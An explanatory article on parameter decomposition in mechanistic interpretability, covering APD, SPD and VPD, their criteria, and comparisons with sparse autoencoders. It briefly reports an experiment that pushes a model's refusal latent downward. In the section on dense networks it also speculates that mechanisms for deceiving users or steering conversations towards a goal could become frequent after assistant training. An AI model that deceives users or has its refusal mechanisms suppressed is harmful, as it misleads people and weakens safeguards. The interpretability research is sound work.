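# Defining neural network features through parameter decomposition

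## Activations, weights and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Most of this work starts by dividing the network into parts, so researchers have to decide what the parts are. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights, the numbers set by training, into pieces that add up to the original weights, and it looks for pieces such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. These pieces are candidates for the steps of the network's algorithm. The method's proponents also use them to define a "feature", a word the field has long used without an agreed meaning, as a property of the input that activates one of those steps.

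### What a layer does

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. A basic layer multiplies its input list x by a grid of numbers, the weight matrix W, so that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The layer then usually adds a constant to each sum (the bias b) and applies a nonlinearity, a simple function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b). Without nonlinearities, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one.

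The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Activations differ from input to input, while the weights that produce them stay fixed after training. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account by the interpretability company behind the newest of these methods, describes activations as the inputs and outputs of the network's computations, and contrasts them with the computations themselves.

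Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention layer moves information from one position in the text to another, through several heads that work in parallel. An MLP consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes the parameters of a small transformer. It has four attention layers with six heads each, four MLPs with 3,072 neurons each, and about 67 million parameters in total. Large commercial models are thousands of times bigger.

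### Reading one direction and writing another

The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one, which means that each is the product uvᵀ of two vectors. For example, if v = (1, 1) and u = (2, 0), multiplying every entry of u by every entry of v gives the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). For the input (3, 1), the inner product with v (multiply entry by entry, then add) is 3 + 1 = 4, and the output is 4 times u, or (8, 0). For the input (1, −1), the inner product is 0, so the output is zero. The output is always a multiple of u, and it depends on the input only through the inner product with v. The matrix is therefore said to read the direction v and write the direction u.

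The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) has rank two. We can split it into a piece with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0) and a piece with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), which reads (1, −1) and writes (0, 1). We call this the diagonal split. We can also split the matrix by columns, into a piece with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0) and a piece with rows (0, 2) and (0, −1). Both splits add up exactly to the original matrix, as do infinitely many others.

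These splits are all arithmetically valid, but the inputs may give a reason to prefer one of them. Suppose every input to the layer is a multiple of (1, 1) or of (1, −1). Under the diagonal split, each input then uses only one piece, and the other returns zero. Under the column split, every input needs both pieces. If the inputs were instead multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the column split would be the one that needs only one piece per input. Parameter decomposition applies this idea to a whole network. It looks for a way to write the weights as a sum in which each input uses as few pieces as possible.

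### Why single neurons make poor units

An obvious alternative is to treat each neuron as a part, and sometimes this works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, describes a study in which Gurnee and colleagues found that some individual neurons in the middle layers of the Pythia language models respond to French text. Gurnee's team tested how much such a neuron matters by ablation, which means removing or shrinking a part of the network to see whether the output changes. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can evidently be a good detector of French even when the larger model performs nearly as well without it.

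In early layers, by contrast, the same study found neurons that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases, though the sum of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other word combinations. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Attention heads and whole layers don't correspond one-to-one with computations either, since a single computation may spread over several of them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long.

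Polysemantic neurons can arise in two ways. In the first, properties have perpendicular directions, but those directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "the text is French" as (1, 1) and "the text is computer code" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both properties, but because the two directions are perpendicular, an inner product with either direction recovers its property without interference from the other.

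The other way is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires the features' directions to overlap and a single decoder to still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

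Their smallest example fits two features into one number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the layer stores h, the first feature minus the second. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present, because h is then 0 and both look absent. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on one in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder captures about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder captures half, however rare the features are. So superposition depends on sparsity (few features present at a time) and on a nonlinearity to remove the interference between features.

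Three features fit into two dimensions in much the same way, as arrows at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is present, the readouts for the other two are negative, and ReLU sets them to zero. When all three are present in equal strength, the arrows sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features.

In these examples, someone chose the features in advance. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so superposition is hard to demonstrate there. Gurnee's team interpreted their compound-word neurons as evidence of superposition, but they did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that combinations of finer features could explain the same pattern.

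### Looking for the units in the activations

If features are overlapping directions in activation space, researchers can try to recover them from a large sample of activations by sparse dictionary learning. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which maps an activation vector h to a much longer vector z = ReLU(Uh + b) and then reconstructs the activation as Dz + c. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to bring the reconstruction close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z, together with the matching column of D, is called a latent. Researchers try to interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active.

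The researcher chooses the number of latents in a dictionary, so that number is not a count of the model's features. Published dictionaries have up to 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the Claude latents ever become active. Shi and colleagues report that the team that released Gemma Scope, a large open set of such dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, explicitly said that 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

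A transcoder has the same architecture, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so that it can replace the layer. Each latent reads one direction and writes another, like a rank-one matrix with a threshold in between. This makes influence easy to trace, because a latent's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times a fixed number, the inner product between the direction it writes and the direction the later latent reads. That number comes from the transcoder, so it holds for the original network only as far as the transcoder is accurate.

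Latents can affect what a model does. In one experiment from late 2025 that Shi and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added harmful intent to the prompts, and recovered to 93% when they pushed a single refusal latent downwards. The researchers did not test broadly for side effects.

### Why some researchers turned to the weights

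In January 2025, Braun and colleagues gave their reasons for decomposing a network's parameters instead of its activations. Most of these reasons concern problems that later work has documented in more detail.

One is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary tends to break a latent into several narrower ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary that has latents for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" but none for punctuation marks in general. Splitting might be progress if the network itself drew these finer distinctions, but the training objective can also cause it when the data contain nothing finer to find. Shi and colleagues report a test in which Makelov and colleagues generated data with only two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents beat the best dictionary of two latents on the combined measure of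 error and sparsity. For features that occupy several dimensions, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that splitting is unavoidable if the dictionary must reconstruct accurately while using fewer latents at a time than the feature has dimensions.

A dictionary also doesn't explain why some latents have similar directions. Braun and colleagues cite a latent for Einstein whose direction is similar to those of latents for physics, for German things and for famous people, which the dictionary lists as separate items. Days of the week and months raise a similar difficulty, since several models represent them as points around a circle. Researchers still dispute whether the circle is one two-dimensional feature or a by-product of many correlated one-dimensional ones. Dictionaries fitted to such curved representations in Llama 3.1 8B used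 far more latents than the curves have dimensions, and a single latent covered only part of the curve. Braun and colleagues suspect that the arrangement of latents reflects what the network does next, so that the Einstein direction lies near physics because the network applies its physics machinery to it. Their experiments on toy networks did not test this conjecture.

Reconstruction error is the easiest of the complaints to measure. Whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct goes unexplained, and it affects the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, built a transcoder with 10 million latents that spans the layers of an 18-layer model, but 39% of the influence they traced from input to output still passed through at least one error term, a placeholder for what the transcoder got wrong. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to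 the trend on GPT-4 levels off above zero. Shi and colleagues rightly treat that floor as an extrapolation, since nobody has proved that the error cannot fall further.

The last complaint is that a dictionary doesn't explain how the network computes a latent. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation after the weights have produced it. A transcoder does better because it models the step from input to output, but it does so with a function of its own. The main objection Bushnaq and colleagues raised in 2026 was that this function has a different mathematical form from the network, which makes its latents hard to relate to the network's actual parameters. They argue that this makes it difficult to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour, and to predict what the network will do on data unlike the data used to fit the function.

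Shi and colleagues stress that these failures come from the methods and are not evidence against superposition itself. Dictionaries also keep improving. In one fault related to splitting, a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one activates instead. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, cut this fault from 0.49 to 0.05 on a spelling test, with slightly worse reconstruction. Better dictionaries may reduce the problems with splitting, geometry and error, but they would still describe activations, or a substitute for a layer, and this is the strongest reason to begin with the weights.

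### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They tried it on three toy networks whose correct decomposition they could work out beforehand, and it recovered the expected parts with small errors. But every part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of computation, and it worked only within a narrow range of settings.

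*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced APD with SPD, a more stable method that needs less compute. SPD builds its parts out of rank-one matrices and tests which ones matter for a given input by ablating the others by random amounts. It succeeded on all the toy networks that APD had handled and on two harder ones where APD had failed. In November 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended the approach to transformers.

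Goodfire published adversarial parameter decomposition in May 2026. It is abbreviated VPD, with the V taken from "adversarial", because APD was already in use. VPD keeps SPD's random ablations, adds a search for the most damaging ones, and was applied to the 67-million-parameter language model. Mostly the same people wrote all three papers, and Shi and colleagues note that no third party has audited the results. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026) introduced a variant that saves computation by recovering only the parts a network uses on a chosen set of data.

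## From mechanisms to features

Researchers who decompose activations usually begin with features and then look for the circuits that connect them. Braun and colleagues reverse the order. They split the weights into mechanisms first, and then define the network's features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". Step by step, the definition works like this:

1. Take a trained network and a large sample of its training data.
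2. Decompose the weights into mechanisms, so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.
3. For each mechanism, collect the inputs on which the network needs it.
4. Find what those inputs have in common. That property is a feature.

If a network needs a certain part of its weights whenever a text mentions a cat, and gives the same output without that part on all other texts, then "mentions a cat" is one of its features. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the APD, SPD and VPD papers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in June 2025 that saying a model has a cat feature roughly means that it has a computation for recognising cats (*Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*).

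The definition uses the data twice, first to find the mechanisms and then to find which inputs activate them. Neither step requires anyone to know what a feature is, so the definition isn't circular. Human judgement is needed only at the end, to describe what those inputs have in common.

### Why look in parameter space

A network stores its weights in many matrices, but we can list all N entries as a single vector in an N-dimensional space called parameter space. Training adjusts this vector a little at a time, so it is natural to look for learned mechanisms in the same space. Braun and colleagues also checked parameter space against several properties they wanted any space of mechanisms to have.

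In parameter space, the full weight vector does everything the network does, and the zero vector does nothing. A single mechanism should do something in between. Braun and colleagues suggest we could take this to mean that candidate mechanisms are vectors that are shorter than the full weight vector and point in a broadly similar direction.

A mechanism should also be able to span multiple neurons, attention heads and layers. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism, using several neurons scattered over several layers. Describing the network neuron by neuron splits this fact into pieces. In parameter space it is still one vector, with nonzero entries wherever the fact is stored and zeros elsewhere. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output when the network relies on the fact, but on all other inputs we can remove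 the vector without affecting the output.

Parameter decomposition also makes superposition easier to accommodate. Each MLP in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a matrix that turns 768 numbers into 3,072. Thousands of features would have to overlap in the 768-dimensional input, but the matrix has about 2.4 million entries, so it is a vector in a space of about 2.4 million dimensions. A decomposition can therefore have far more parts than the layer has neurons and still give each one a separate direction. A network still can't implement more mechanisms than it has parameters, whereas sparse dictionaries have no comparable limit on their number of latents.

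Finally, a mechanism may need more than one dimension. If a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle, it could compute "three days later" by rotating the circle. This rotation has rank two, but it can be a single part of a parameter decomposition.

### Faithful, minimal and simple

Because we can split a vector into a sum in infinitely many ways, the definition needs a rule for choosing among them. Braun and colleagues take theirs from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the shortest one. Here the account has to cover how the network computes its output on each input, and it consists of the parts that the network uses on that input. A short account has few parts, and each part takes little space to describe. This leads to three criteria:

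- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few parts as possible to reproduce its output on each input.
- Simplicity: each part involves as little computational machinery as possible. APD measures this by adding up the ranks of the part's matrices.

Each criterion rules out an easy answer that satisfies the other two. Keeping the whole network as a single part is faithful and uses one part per input, but the part isn't simple. Splitting the network into individual neurons is faithful and gives simple parts, but most inputs need a great many of them. Without faithfulness, we could replace the network with different weights that behave the same way.

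Bushnaq and colleagues add a fourth criterion, mechanistic faithfulness, to rule out a kind of cheating. Suppose we invent a separate low-rank part for every training example, chosen to reproduce the network's output on that example. We then add one filler part, which no example needs, so that the parts sum to the network's parameters. This decomposition gives the right output on every training example using only one part at a time. But it is a lookup table, and the only "features" we would get from it are properties such as being a particular training example. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to stay the same when we switch any of the supposedly unimportant parts back on. The lookup table fails this test because the parts made for other examples would change the output.

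### Cats, cars and the older definitions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature, which Braun and colleagues use to test their own. The most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature, so "cat OR car" qualifies just as well as "cat", although only "cat" looks like a basic concept.

A small example shows why the mechanism-first definition favours the features "cat" and "car" over "cat OR car". Suppose a layer represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "car" as (0, 1), and the next weight matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). If we keep the matrix whole, it is one part of rank two that the network needs for every text with a cat or a car, so "cat OR car" is a feature. We could instead split it into a piece with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and a piece with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). The network then needs only one piece, of rank one, for a text with only a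 cat or only a car. It needs both pieces for a text with both, but their total rank is still two. The criteria therefore favour the split, which gives a cat mechanism and a car mechanism.

The answer changes if the network has a mechanism that responds to cats and cars in the same way. Suppose one neuron adds the two numbers and outputs 1 for a cat and 1 for a car, and the next matrix maps its output to a direction that means "has an owner". This matrix receives the same 1 in both cases, so no way of splitting it could separate the cats from the cars. Here "cat OR car" is a feature, and Braun and colleagues allow for this exception.

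The weights that feed the neuron are harder to classify. They read the direction (1, 1), and we could keep them as one part or split them into a part that reads (1, 0) and a part that reads (0, 1). For a text with only a cat or only a car, either choice uses one rank-one part, so the two choices tie on the criteria.

Rank can also fail in the other direction, because a single rank-one part may serve two purposes. A part that reads (1, −1) gives 1 for a cat and −1 for a car, and later layers could use the two signs for entirely different things. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a part seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether its inner product with the input was strongly positive or strongly negative. VPD therefore adds a penalty on parts that many inputs need, which encourages them to split. If texts with both a cat and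 a car are rare, the same penalty would also settle the tie in favour of two separate parts. Whether "cat OR car" counts as one feature then depends partly on the method's settings and not only on the network.

Another older definition equates features with properties that people can interpret, which excludes any concept a network has learned that people don't yet understand. Under the mechanism-first definition, a property can be a feature even if nobody has described it or the description is wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues found two parts of an attention layer that tend to activate right after the first token (a word or word fragment) of a text. Their automated labelling system seems to have missed this pattern, probably because the pattern concerns position rather than meaning.

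The last of the three defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Braun and colleagues object that this explains something in one network by appealing to something in another, and that it may not cover features with several dimensions. Their own definition refers only to the network being studied. But under the older definition, different networks can be expected to share features, an advantage that Braun and colleagues don't discuss. If features depend on one network's mechanisms, researchers have to investigate separately whether other networks have the same features.

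### Information without a mechanism, and mechanisms without a property

Under the new definition, a property can be easy to read from the activations without being a feature. In the network with separate cat and car mechanisms, a researcher could train a probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, to detect "cat OR car" by adding the two numbers. The probe would be perfectly accurate, but nothing in the network reads that sum. Its accuracy would show that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

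Conversely, a part can plainly be a step in the network's algorithm even though the inputs that need it have almost nothing in common that sets them apart from the rest of the data. Bushnaq and colleagues found two such parts in one attention layer of their language model. The parts help the model attend to recent tokens, and it needs them on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Sharkey gave Filan a hypothetical example of the same kind, a network that squeezes its input into a few dimensions, rotates the result and then expands it again. Every input needs the whole rotation, so the decomposition should represent it as a single part that is always active.

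Braun and colleagues accept this consequence. They think of the parts as steps in an algorithm, some of which respond to a particular property of the input, and they use the word "feature" only for those properties. Mechanisms are therefore more general than features, and a complete list of a network's features could leave out some of the mechanisms it uses most.

### Two meanings of "active"

So far, an "active" mechanism has meant one that the network needs on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish this meaning from a more local one and use both.

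The first is causal importance. VPD trains a separate function to assign a number between 0 and 1 to every rank-one part, or subcomponent, for each token. A value of 0 means we can remove the subcomponent, fully or partly, without affecting the model's output, and a value of 1 means we can't.

The other is subcomponent activation, which measures how strongly the subcomponent responds to the activations it receives. For a subcomponent uvᵀ, it is the inner product of v with the incoming activations, multiplied by the length of u. In the earlier example, where the inner product was 4 and u was (2, 0), the subcomponent activation is 4 × 2 = 8. It does not depend on later layers.

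With superposition, a subcomponent can be active without being causally important. In the earlier example of three arrows of length one at 120 degrees, three subcomponents could each read one arrow and write to a separate output with strength one. When only the first feature is present, the subcomponent activations are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU discards the two negative values, so removing those two subcomponents doesn't change the output, and only the first is causally important. A transcoder handles this interference differently, by applying a threshold to each latent that immediately determines whether it is active.

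The definition of a feature relies on causal importance, so whether a token has a feature depends on what the rest of the network does. A subcomponent can respond strongly to a token and still be unimportant because later layers suppress its effect. Two tokens with identical activations at one layer can even differ in whether they have the feature, if the surrounding text leads later layers to process them differently.

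Importance is also a matter of degree, so a feature has a blurry boundary. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above 0, the model's loss on held-out text was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the intact model. Raising the cut-off to 0.1 barely changed the loss (2.95) but greatly changed which tokens counted as examples. With the faint cases gone, a language model judge could much more easily pick out an unrelated example from a group. The higher cut-off is sensible, but researchers choose it, and their choice determines which inputs have the feature.

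### How much depends on the researcher's choices

The data matter at least as much as the cut-off. Filan illustrated this by imagining APD applied to a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer both work whenever the car is running, so a description that treats them as one part is at least as short as one that treats them as two, and APD might merge them.

Sharkey replied that the answer depends on which function of the car we want to explain and which situations we look at. If the function is getting a person from A to B and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it barely changes the journey. The brakes and the engine are separate mechanisms because the car sometimes moves while nobody is braking. Filan concluded that a sample of situations with too little variety could merge mechanisms that a wider sample would separate, and Sharkey agreed.

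He regards this dependence as unavoidable, since what a network does depends on its inputs. As a check, he suggested decomposing a model using its training data, then again using altered versions or large subsets of those data, to see whether the same parts come back. He expects the agreement to break down if someone chooses the data adversarially enough. His reply is convincing for claims about ordinary inputs, but less reassuring about how a model will behave in circumstances the sample doesn't cover, because nothing distinguishes a mechanism from the rest of the weights if no input in the sample requires it.

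The result also depends on how closely the reduced network must match the original. If we allow only a very small error, we can remove fewer parts, so more count as active. Sharkey told Filan that he doubts there is a single best decomposition and expects a range of trade-offs between accuracy and length.

How to measure simplicity is the least settled choice. APD counts rank separately in each layer, so it may penalize a computation spread over several layers more than essentially the same computation within one layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this could make spread-out mechanisms harder to find, even though the freedom to cross layers was one of their reasons for working in parameter space. Bushnaq and colleagues say the field has no principled, general measure of how simple a part is. They want a short description of the computation, including what the nonlinearities do, and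 treat a short description of the weights in use only as a stand-in for it.

However, parameter decomposition leaves researchers less freedom than its main competitors do. The wider layer in a transcoder can carry out computations that the original architecture couldn't, whereas any combination of parameter components is still a set of weights for that architecture. Researchers can choose how to divide the network, but they can't replace it with a different kind of network.

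### Networks that use everything at once

Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that, in most networks, each input uses only some of the mechanisms, or uses some more than others. If every input used them all equally, the minimality criterion couldn't help identify them.

Some networks probably violate the assumption. Filan asked about small, well-studied networks trained on modular addition or on the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. Sharkey thought it possible that every mechanism in such a network is always active, so that APD would just return the original network. He called this "a bullet I'm willing to bite" because these are special networks, trained quite differently from language models.

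For language models, the evidence so far is encouraging but not conclusive. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents that are used somewhere in the data, and the model needs an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%, per token. But the decomposition is trained to keep that number low, and the model predicts text noticeably worse when only those subcomponents remain. The sparse description is therefore approximate and omits some of what the model does.

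A more specific worry is that the mechanisms people most want to understand may be the least sparse. While a model learns to predict web text, it might only occasionally use mechanisms for deceiving a user or steering a conversation towards a goal. If later training turned the model into an assistant that relied on these mechanisms, they could be active on a large share of tokens.

VPD found two frequently used parts that help the model attend to recent tokens, but two frequent mechanisms can be hard to tell apart. If every token needs two rank-one mechanisms, A and B, in the same matrix, keeping them separate uses two units of rank per token, and so does any other way of dividing their sum into two pieces. The method therefore doesn't favour the right division. If 1% of tokens need B but not A, the right division uses 1.99 units on average and the others still use 2. The difference is only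 half a percent, and nobody knows whether the optimisation would reliably find the right division in a large model. Separating rare mechanisms greatly reduces the rank used when the data contain enough examples, but a sample may contain hardly any.

### Whether there are true mechanisms to find

A final objection is that a trained network may have no true mechanisms. Filan came to this question by asking why minimality counts the parts used on each input rather than the total number of parts. Suppose a decomposition uses parts 1, 3 and 5 for one input, and parts 2, 4 and 6 for another. Each input uses three parts, so by the per-input count this decomposition is as minimal as one that uses the same three parts for both inputs.

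Sharkey answered that sharing is desirable, and the two of them worked out why it should happen. The parts have to reproduce what the network does, so if the network uses the same weights for both inputs, training pulls both sets of parts towards those weights and the sets merge. Faithfulness also helps, because two full copies of the same weights would add up to twice the original.

Filan pointed out that this explanation seems to presuppose a correct decomposition that the method can approach. The alternative is that researchers are constructing the most convenient description they can. Sharkey said he hadn't made up his mind. He observed that even when someone designs a toy network by hand, the designer's account of it is special only in being shorter and simpler than equally accurate accounts. Bushnaq and colleagues are similarly cautious, and note that calling their parts the "ground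 truth" first requires accepting that networks larger than toy models have true mechanisms.

An ablation can settle whether a network gives the same output on a particular input without a particular piece of its weights, even if the network has no unique set of mechanisms. But in that case, two researchers who chose different data, error tolerances or measures of simplicity could find different mechanisms in the same network, and therefore different features, without either having made a mistake.

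## Splitting the weights into simple parts

Parameter faithfulness and simplicity are conditions on the parts themselves, so we can examine them before asking which parts a network needs for a given input. APD, SPD and VPD impose these conditions differently, and most changes from one method to the next address a specific failure.

### Making the parts add up

In APD, each parameter component is a vector with one entry for each of the network's weights. To make the components sum to the network's weights, Braun and colleagues penalise the squared difference between each weight and the sum of its matching entries. If a weight is 2.0 and the matching entries in three components are 1.2, 0 and 0.7, the entries sum to 1.9 and the penalty for that weight is (2.0 − 1.9)² = 0.01.

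This penalty depends only on the sum of the components' entries for each weight. Entries of 100, 0 and −98.1 also sum to 1.9, so they incur the same penalty. The other criteria have to determine how the components divide the weight between them.

To avoid storing many components the size of the whole network, Bushnaq and colleagues start from much smaller pieces in the SPD paper. They write each weight matrix W separately as a sum of subcomponents:

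W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

SPD keeps APD's squared-error penalty, so the sum of the subcomponents only approximates W. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but we can treat it as a vector in the full parameter space, with zeros in every other matrix. Adding subcomponents from several matrices then gives a component of the same kind as APD's.

The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the rank of the matrix. For example, the three arrows at 120 degrees from earlier form the columns of a matrix with two rows. This matrix has rank two, but we can write it as a sum of three rank-one pieces, each of which keeps one column and sets the others to zero. If only one feature is present at a time, each input needs only one piece.

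Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break a matrix into rank-one pieces, couldn't find this split. It requires the pieces' input directions to be perpendicular to each other, and their output directions too, so it never returns more pieces than the matrix's rank. Here that means at most two pieces, too few for each of the three features to have its own. SPD and VPD drop this requirement. In VPD's language model, the matrix that feeds each MLP has rank at most 768, and VPD splits it into 3,072 subcomponents.

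### Turning the error into a part

Squared-error training always leaves some mismatch between the subcomponents and the weights. The VPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues turns this mismatch into an extra part of each matrix, called the Δ-component:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ)

With Δ included, the parts add up to W exactly. This is trivial on its own, since we could set every subcomponent to zero and leave the entire matrix in Δ. The lookup table in the previous section also had a filler part that made up the difference.

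VPD prevents this by requiring that Δ be removable on every token. It fixes Δ's causal importance at 0. During training, it multiplies Δ by numbers between 0 and 1, chosen either at random or to damage the output, and penalizes any resulting change in the model's output. If Δ contains something the model relies on, removing it changes the output, so training moves that content into the subcomponents.

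These ablation tests are imperfect, and Δ can have a high rank, so it could contain a complicated computation that the tests miss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also penalise the squared size of Δ, using the same formula that SPD used for faithfulness. They found that the exact strength of this penalty mattered little, provided it was large enough. Training also begins with 400 steps that only fit the subcomponents to the weights.

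The remainder, Δ, ended up small but not negligible. Removing it while keeping every subcomponent raised the model's loss on held-out text from 2.71 to 2.72. The original model had reached that higher loss after about 82% of its training, so Δ still accounts for some of what the model learned late in training. Part of the remainder may be unavoidable. The query and key matrices, which together determine which positions an attention head attends to, are 768 by 768, but VPD gives each one only 512 subcomponents. Each subcomponent has rank one, so their sum can't have a rank greater than 512. If a trained matrix has a higher rank, the rest has to stay in Δ.

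The exact sum also covers only the 24 matrices that VPD decomposes, which contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Most of the remaining parameters are in the embedding, which converts tokens to vectors and back, and VPD leaves it whole. APD and SPD similarly leave the biases whole and treat them as one component that is active on every input.

### Penalising rank

APD's components can have any rank, so the method needs a penalty to keep them simple. Braun and colleagues derive one by counting the bits it takes to describe the components in use on an input. With C components to choose from, it takes log₂(C) bits to name one. They charge a further α bits for each unit of rank, adding up the ranks of the component's matrices across layers. The cost of an input is then the sum, over its active components, of

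log₂(C) + α × (total rank of the component)

Suppose two rank-one pieces are always active together. Their description length is 2 log₂(C) + 2α as separate components and log₂(C) + 2α as a single rank-two component, so merging them shortens the description. If they are rarely active together, merging them lengthens the description for many inputs by including a piece those inputs don't need. The number α controls how finely the network is split. At α = 0 the shortest description treats the whole network as a single component, and as α grows without limit every component ends up with rank one.

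Gradient descent can't minimise rank directly, because rank is a whole number and doesn't change smoothly with the weights. APD instead uses singular values, the sizes of the pieces in a singular value decomposition. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. The diagonal split from the first section is a singular value decomposition, since its pieces read the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) and write the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its singular values are √8 ≈ 2.8 and √2 ≈ 1.4.

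APD penalizes the active components by raising each singular value of their matrices to a power p between 0 and 1 and adding up the results. For a single matrix, this sum is the p-th power of the Schatten norm. With p = ½, the penalty is √5 ≈ 2.2 for a matrix with singular values 5 and 0, and √3 + √4 ≈ 3.7 for one with singular values 3 and 4, even though the squared entries of both matrices add up to 25. Training therefore tends to concentrate a component's weights in a few directions.

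Unlike rank, the Schatten penalty also falls when a matrix shrinks. In a toy network with features in superposition, APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 7% to 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the penalty contributed to this shrinkage by conflicting with the requirement to reproduce the network's output.

SPD needs no Schatten penalty, because every subcomponent has rank one from the start. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that they no longer needed to optimise for simplicity at all. The earlier APD paper contained some evidence for limiting parts to rank one. In a toy network with two MLP layers, some APD components handled two input features at once. This stopped when Braun and colleagues limited each component to rank one in each layer, because handling two features in that network required a higher rank.

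### When rank one is not simple enough

The VPD paper gives an example in which that conclusion fails. It comes from *ping pong computation in superposition*, a LessWrong post that describes how to build a network whose circuits share neurons without error, provided that exactly one circuit runs at a time. In Bushnaq and colleagues' version, 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers of width 21. The circuits come in groups of eight that share their starting or ending neurons.

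Consider eight circuits that end at the same neurons and therefore write the same direction u. Their pieces of the weight matrix are uv₁ᵀ, uv₂ᵀ and so on up to uv₈ᵀ. These add up to

u(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ

The sum is also a rank-one matrix, although it combines eight circuits. When only the third circuit is active, the input has no component along the other seven circuits' input directions, so the sum gives the same output as uv₃ᵀ alone.

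A decomposition with one subcomponent for each group of eight is faithful, and every subcomponent has rank one. It is also as minimal as the correct decomposition into 64, because both need one active subcomponent per matrix on any input. But it is a worse account of the network, because each subcomponent responds to eight unrelated things. The subcomponents mentioned in the previous section that seemed to serve two purposes may have a milder form of this fault.

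VPD's penalty on parts that many inputs need, called the frequency penalty, breaks this tie. For each subcomponent, take its causal importance g on every token in a batch, raise it to a power p, and call the sum S. The penalty is

(1 / number of tokens) × the sum over all subcomponents of S × log₂(1 + S)

VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training. As p approaches 0, S approaches the number of tokens on which the network needs the subcomponent.

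The logarithm penalizes one frequently used subcomponent more than several rarer ones that cover the same tokens. For example, suppose a merged subcomponent is important on 800 tokens, and each of the eight circuits inside it accounts for 100 of them. Before we divide by the number of tokens, the merged subcomponent's penalty is 800 × log₂(801) ≈ 7,717. Eight separate subcomponents have a total penalty of 8 × 100 × log₂(101) ≈ 5,327, which is 31% lower. The ordinary minimality penalty, which adds up S without the logarithm, is 800 in both cases.

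Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, but they also justify it in terms of description length. If we store a subcomponent's numbers with limited precision, the rounding error slightly damages the output on every token that needs that subcomponent. A subcomponent that more tokens need must therefore be stored more precisely to keep the total damage below a fixed limit. If the damage on each token grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent needed by four times as many tokens requires one extra bit per number. The argument depends on equal rounding errors doing about the same damage for every subcomponent and token, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

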